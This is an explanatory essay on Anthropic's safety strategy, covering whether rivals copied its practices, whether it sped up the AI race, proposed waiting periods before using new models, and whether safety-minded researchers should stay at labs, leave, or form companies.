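Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic now has more than 5,000 employees. Its shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Its market value was about $1.76 trillion after one day but has since fallen closer to $1 trillion.

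Money is the most obvious advantage of this route. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic needed little more than a day to take in as much as Canada and Germany have offered LawZero in total. Its revenue nearly covered its operating expenses, so it can do safety research on frontier models without asking a foundation to pay for the models.

Anthropic also hopes to change its rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls this strategy a "Race to the Top". Anthropic publishes safety methods that others can use, shows that a careful company can succeed, and relies on competition for staff and customers to make other labs follow. When recruits say they joined because of a particular safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few have done so, those companies nearly always become more interested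 in the practice.

This is plausible, because the labs compete fiercely for a small pool of researchers. But Amodei doesn't name the practices or the companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but suspects that some candidates praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about how important it is.

There is less evidence that safety attracts customers. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports on nine decisions that Amodei says hurt Anthropic commercially. Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but at first gave access only to a few partners that defend against cyberattacks. It released the models generally in June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. Amodei thinks the delay probably gave up a significant part of a lead of several months. He also says rivals sometimes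 use the strictness of Anthropic's biological safeguards to win customers from it.

These decisions are good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up business for safety. But they count against the claim that safety attracts customers, since a rival has little commercial reason to copy a precaution that loses them.

### What rivals copied

Safety frameworks are the best example of a practice that spread from Anthropic. It published the first in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Anthropic took the idea from METR, a nonprofit that deserves part of the credit, but only a company could show that a frontier lab could operate under such a policy.

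A second practice is embedding evaluators, outsiders who work inside a lab with roughly an employee's access. Anthropic committed to this in September 2026. Amodei points out that the White House accord, which Google, OpenAI and others signed on 29 September, urged similar steps. The accord is much weaker evidence of adoption, because signing it required little of the companies and OpenAI had already let investigators from METR into its offices that August. It is unclear whether any rival has since given evaluators the standing access that Anthropic has.

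Anthropic has also followed a rival's example. Labs normally keep their models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, secret, but OpenAI had begun publishing its figures by the end of November. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, thought OpenAI clearly wanted Anthropic to do the same. Anthropic published its own figures on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. So companies can push each other towards openness even when the first to act is not the one known for safety.

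### Did Anthropic speed up the race?

In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) describes leaving Anthropic after nearly two years, partly from doubt that the world was better off for the company's existence. By Zarkesh's account, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to work on making models more capable at all. Later it aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually it came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI, as desirable.

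Zarkesh thinks Anthropic has sped up the race by building better models and putting pressure on OpenAI and Google. It has also helped Chinese developers, who train their own models on the outputs of Anthropic's models. Zarkesh's less familiar criticism is that Anthropic erodes the trust the labs would need to agree to slow down together. It justifies staying ahead partly by saying that its competitors can't be trusted to develop AI safely, which gives its staff a reason to keep thinking badly of them.

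Amodei partly accepts this, writing that a leading company can pull the others up with more force, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He adds that the strategy still works for a company that isn't in the lead, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz takes this as a reason not to lead.

ChatGPT had already set off a race between Google and OpenAI by early 2023, so Anthropic did not start it. Anthropic's effect on the race is probably larger now, because if it led by several months in early 2026, as Amodei says, it was setting the pace for everyone else.

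Whether that was worth it depends on how hard AI safety is. In Mowshowitz's view, Anthropic looks very good to someone who thinks competence and caution will be enough, but someone who thinks the problems go well beyond that will see even the most careful lab in the race as heading for disaster. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, thinks Anthropic has probably improved some competitors' safety practices. But CA23 sees a flaw in its apparent plan to build a lead and then use that time for safety research, because CA23 expects the lead to be less than a month when Anthropic would use it.

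Some of Anthropic's former allies have turned against it. The Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), joined a public statement against Anthropic's safety branding the day before the company's shares began trading. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Nate Soares writes in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) that he is unsure whether it can be right to build a dangerous technology because others would build it less safely. He argues that a company that does so must also do everything in its power to change the circumstances that seem to require it.

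This could damage the strategy, which depends on safety-minded people wanting to work at Anthropic, though none of it measures how much the company sped up the race.

### What one company can do alone

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that spending more on safety was no longer enough and that labs also had to increase their models' capabilities more slowly. In the November sequel, he described what Anthropic would do without waiting for anyone else. It had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the weights from theft and improve the model's alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the delay. As an experiment, Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to help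 build more capable ones.

Amodei wants the law to impose a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, on every frontier lab. Within two days of his essay, outside researchers had used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate what such waits would achieve (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*; Gould and Bostock, 2026, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*).

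| Estimated delay to | 14-day wait | Longer wait |
|---|---|---|
| AI that fully automates AI research (Lifland) | about 2 weeks | about 2 months, for 60–90 days |
| AI that can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | about 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months, for 60–90 days |
| Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days | 126 days, for 60 days |

The total delay can be longer than a single wait because each new model has to wait. But each wait sets the lab back by less than the full 14 or 60 days of progress, because it can continue its research with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The two sets of estimates come from the same forecasting model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation, and Lifland stresses how uncertain they are.

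Amodei had hoped that slowing down might gain a year or two, but by these estimates even the longer wait would fall well short of that. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026), who thinks the labs need to stop altogether, was almost speechless at an offer of 14 days.

Lifland estimates that the six-week training delay puts off dangerous abilities by only two or three days. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Both could be right, because a delay can erase much of one company's lead while hardly slowing AI as a whole. Judging this delay by time alone is also a little unfair, since Anthropic wanted it for security and alignment work, which could be valuable even if dangerous abilities arrive almost as soon.

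Anthropic needs a government for anything stronger, because a company can open itself to inspectors but can't give anyone the power to stop its competitors. Amodei proposes that every frontier lab assess the risks before training a new model or using one internally, submit to outside testing and admit embedded evaluators. He also wants the government to be able to block a release or a training run.

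*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that AI legislation has largely stalled in Congress, though it could move when Democrats take control of both houses in January. Anthropic's commercial success probably helps it get a hearing in Washington, but it also gives lawmakers a reason to be wary. In his essay, Amodei says that a federal law should mostly leave states free to go further, but a draft Anthropic bill that leaked in October would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz was not sure it was better than passing nothing.

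### The case for staying inside a lab

Staff at a frontier lab know about new abilities and failures before the public does, and they can experiment on models that no university could afford to train. For example, they could test whether EleutherAI's data filtering would work on a much larger model, which EleutherAI could only guess at.

Staff inside the labs may also be able to influence decisions, but they don't always side with the people worried about safety. In November 2023, OpenAI's employees used their influence to bring back Sam Altman.

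In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, signed a letter calling for ways to slow automated AI development. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic then took steps to pause training, partly in response. This is probably the best evidence that staff inside the labs can shape frontier AI, though it is hard to separate the letter's effect from that of the incidents the companies were investigating at the time. Both companies were also reportedly working on more powerful models during the investigations.

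### Bengio's appeal to leave

In an open letter to AI researchers on 8 October 2026, Bengio told those who truly put safety first: "it is time for you to leave frontier AI companies". He argued that the companies' safety work was not slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with releasing the next model. He also doubted that governments would regulate in time.

The letter is gentler than that sentence suggests. Bengio says he isn't judging people who stay, and agrees that they have far more information and resources than the public. He asks them to reflect honestly on whether they want to be part of the effort. He knows from his own career how easy it is to believe whatever lets you keep doing work you love. Zarkesh had a similar experience and recognised the extent of this bias only after leaving.

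Bengio also had a conflict of interest, since he was using the letter to recruit for LawZero, which he says lacks time and people. But the staff numbers partly support his case. If ten researchers left Anthropic, it would lose 0.2 percent of its staff. LawZero started with about 15 people, so the same ten could change what it was able to attempt.

One objection to leaving is that if everyone who worries about safety does so, the labs will carry on with people who worry less. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, suggests that the loss may be small. In an interview that Bengio quotes, he describes colleagues who had accepted the race as inevitable and concentrated on making their own work as safe as possible. If that is typical, many of them are not using whatever influence they have, whereas Coxon's resignation made headlines around the world.

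Whether someone should stay at a lab probably depends on their job. Someone who protects a model's weights or has a say in whether it is released would be hard to replace with an outsider. Someone who mainly works on making the next model more capable gives up much less influence over safety by leaving, and may slow the race slightly.

### Should safety groups be companies too?

Some people in AI safety think more of the field's organisations should sell products or services. Nonprofits depend on a few donors, so one donor's collapse can hurt many of them at once. The FTX Future Fund had given roughly $32 million to AI safety projects when it collapsed in 2022. A company has many more investors to approach than a nonprofit has donors, and it can offer shares to attract staff.

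Supporters also argue that sales are a good test of whether work is useful. A research group can spend years persuading grantmakers that its work is useful, but a company soon finds out if nobody wants its product. And once businesses can buy a safety tool, a government can more easily require them to use one.

The main objection to a safety-minded company is that customers will pay to prevent everyday accidents but not rare catastrophes, so the need for sales would pull the company away from work on catastrophes even if its founders cared most about that work. Founders may also give up their original aims through a series of compromises that each seem reasonable, and OpenAI's restructuring is the usual cautionary example.

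Supporters often point to companies that improved safety only when neglecting it became expensive. In January 2026, for example, xAI announced new technical limits on its chatbot Grok after California's attorney general began investigating sexualised images of real people. This is better evidence for enforcing the law than for turning charities into companies. Legal pressure would create demand for safety tools, but a nonprofit could supply them too.

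A company seems the better choice for guardrails and monitoring tools that businesses already want. It is a poor choice for judging whether a lab's model is too dangerous to release, because an evaluator that needs the lab's fees has a reason to be lenient.

### Paying researchers who work for no lab

Donors could also pay individual researchers who aren't employed in the industry. These researchers have no product to sell or lead to protect, so they can publish results that a lab would rather keep quiet. The estimates of Anthropic's waiting period, for example, took a day or two and needed no secret data, and they gave lawmakers a much better idea of what a 60-day rule would do.

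But independence doesn't give researchers access to the labs. METR had to leave most of its evidence about Anthropic's research speed out of its public report, and a researcher with no agreement would have seen none of it. Independence also depends on funding. Researchers who lived on grants from the OpenAI Foundation, for example, would not be fully independent of the labs, because nearly all of the foundation's wealth is in OpenAI.

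### Which of these claims could be checked

| Claim | What would test it | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals copy Anthropic's safety practices | Dates, and rivals' own records of why they changed | Good for safety frameworks, thin for the rest |
| Anthropic sped up the race | Rivals' plans before and after its releases | Amodei concedes some effect; no public measurement |
| Staff can change a lab's decisions | Internal records of objections and what followed | OpenAI in 2023; the 2026 training pauses, in part |
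| Safety-minded staff do more good by leaving | Following similar researchers who left and who stayed | Personal accounts |
| Safety groups do better as companies | Tracking every group founded in one year, failures included | Examples that each side picked |
| Independent researchers add something labs don't | Whether lawmakers or labs act on their findings | Useful analysis, but no clear case yet of a changed decision |

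The labs hold most of the records that would settle the first three claims. Anthropic could start by naming the practices its recruits mentioned to other companies, with dates, so that outsiders could check whether those companies then changed anything.
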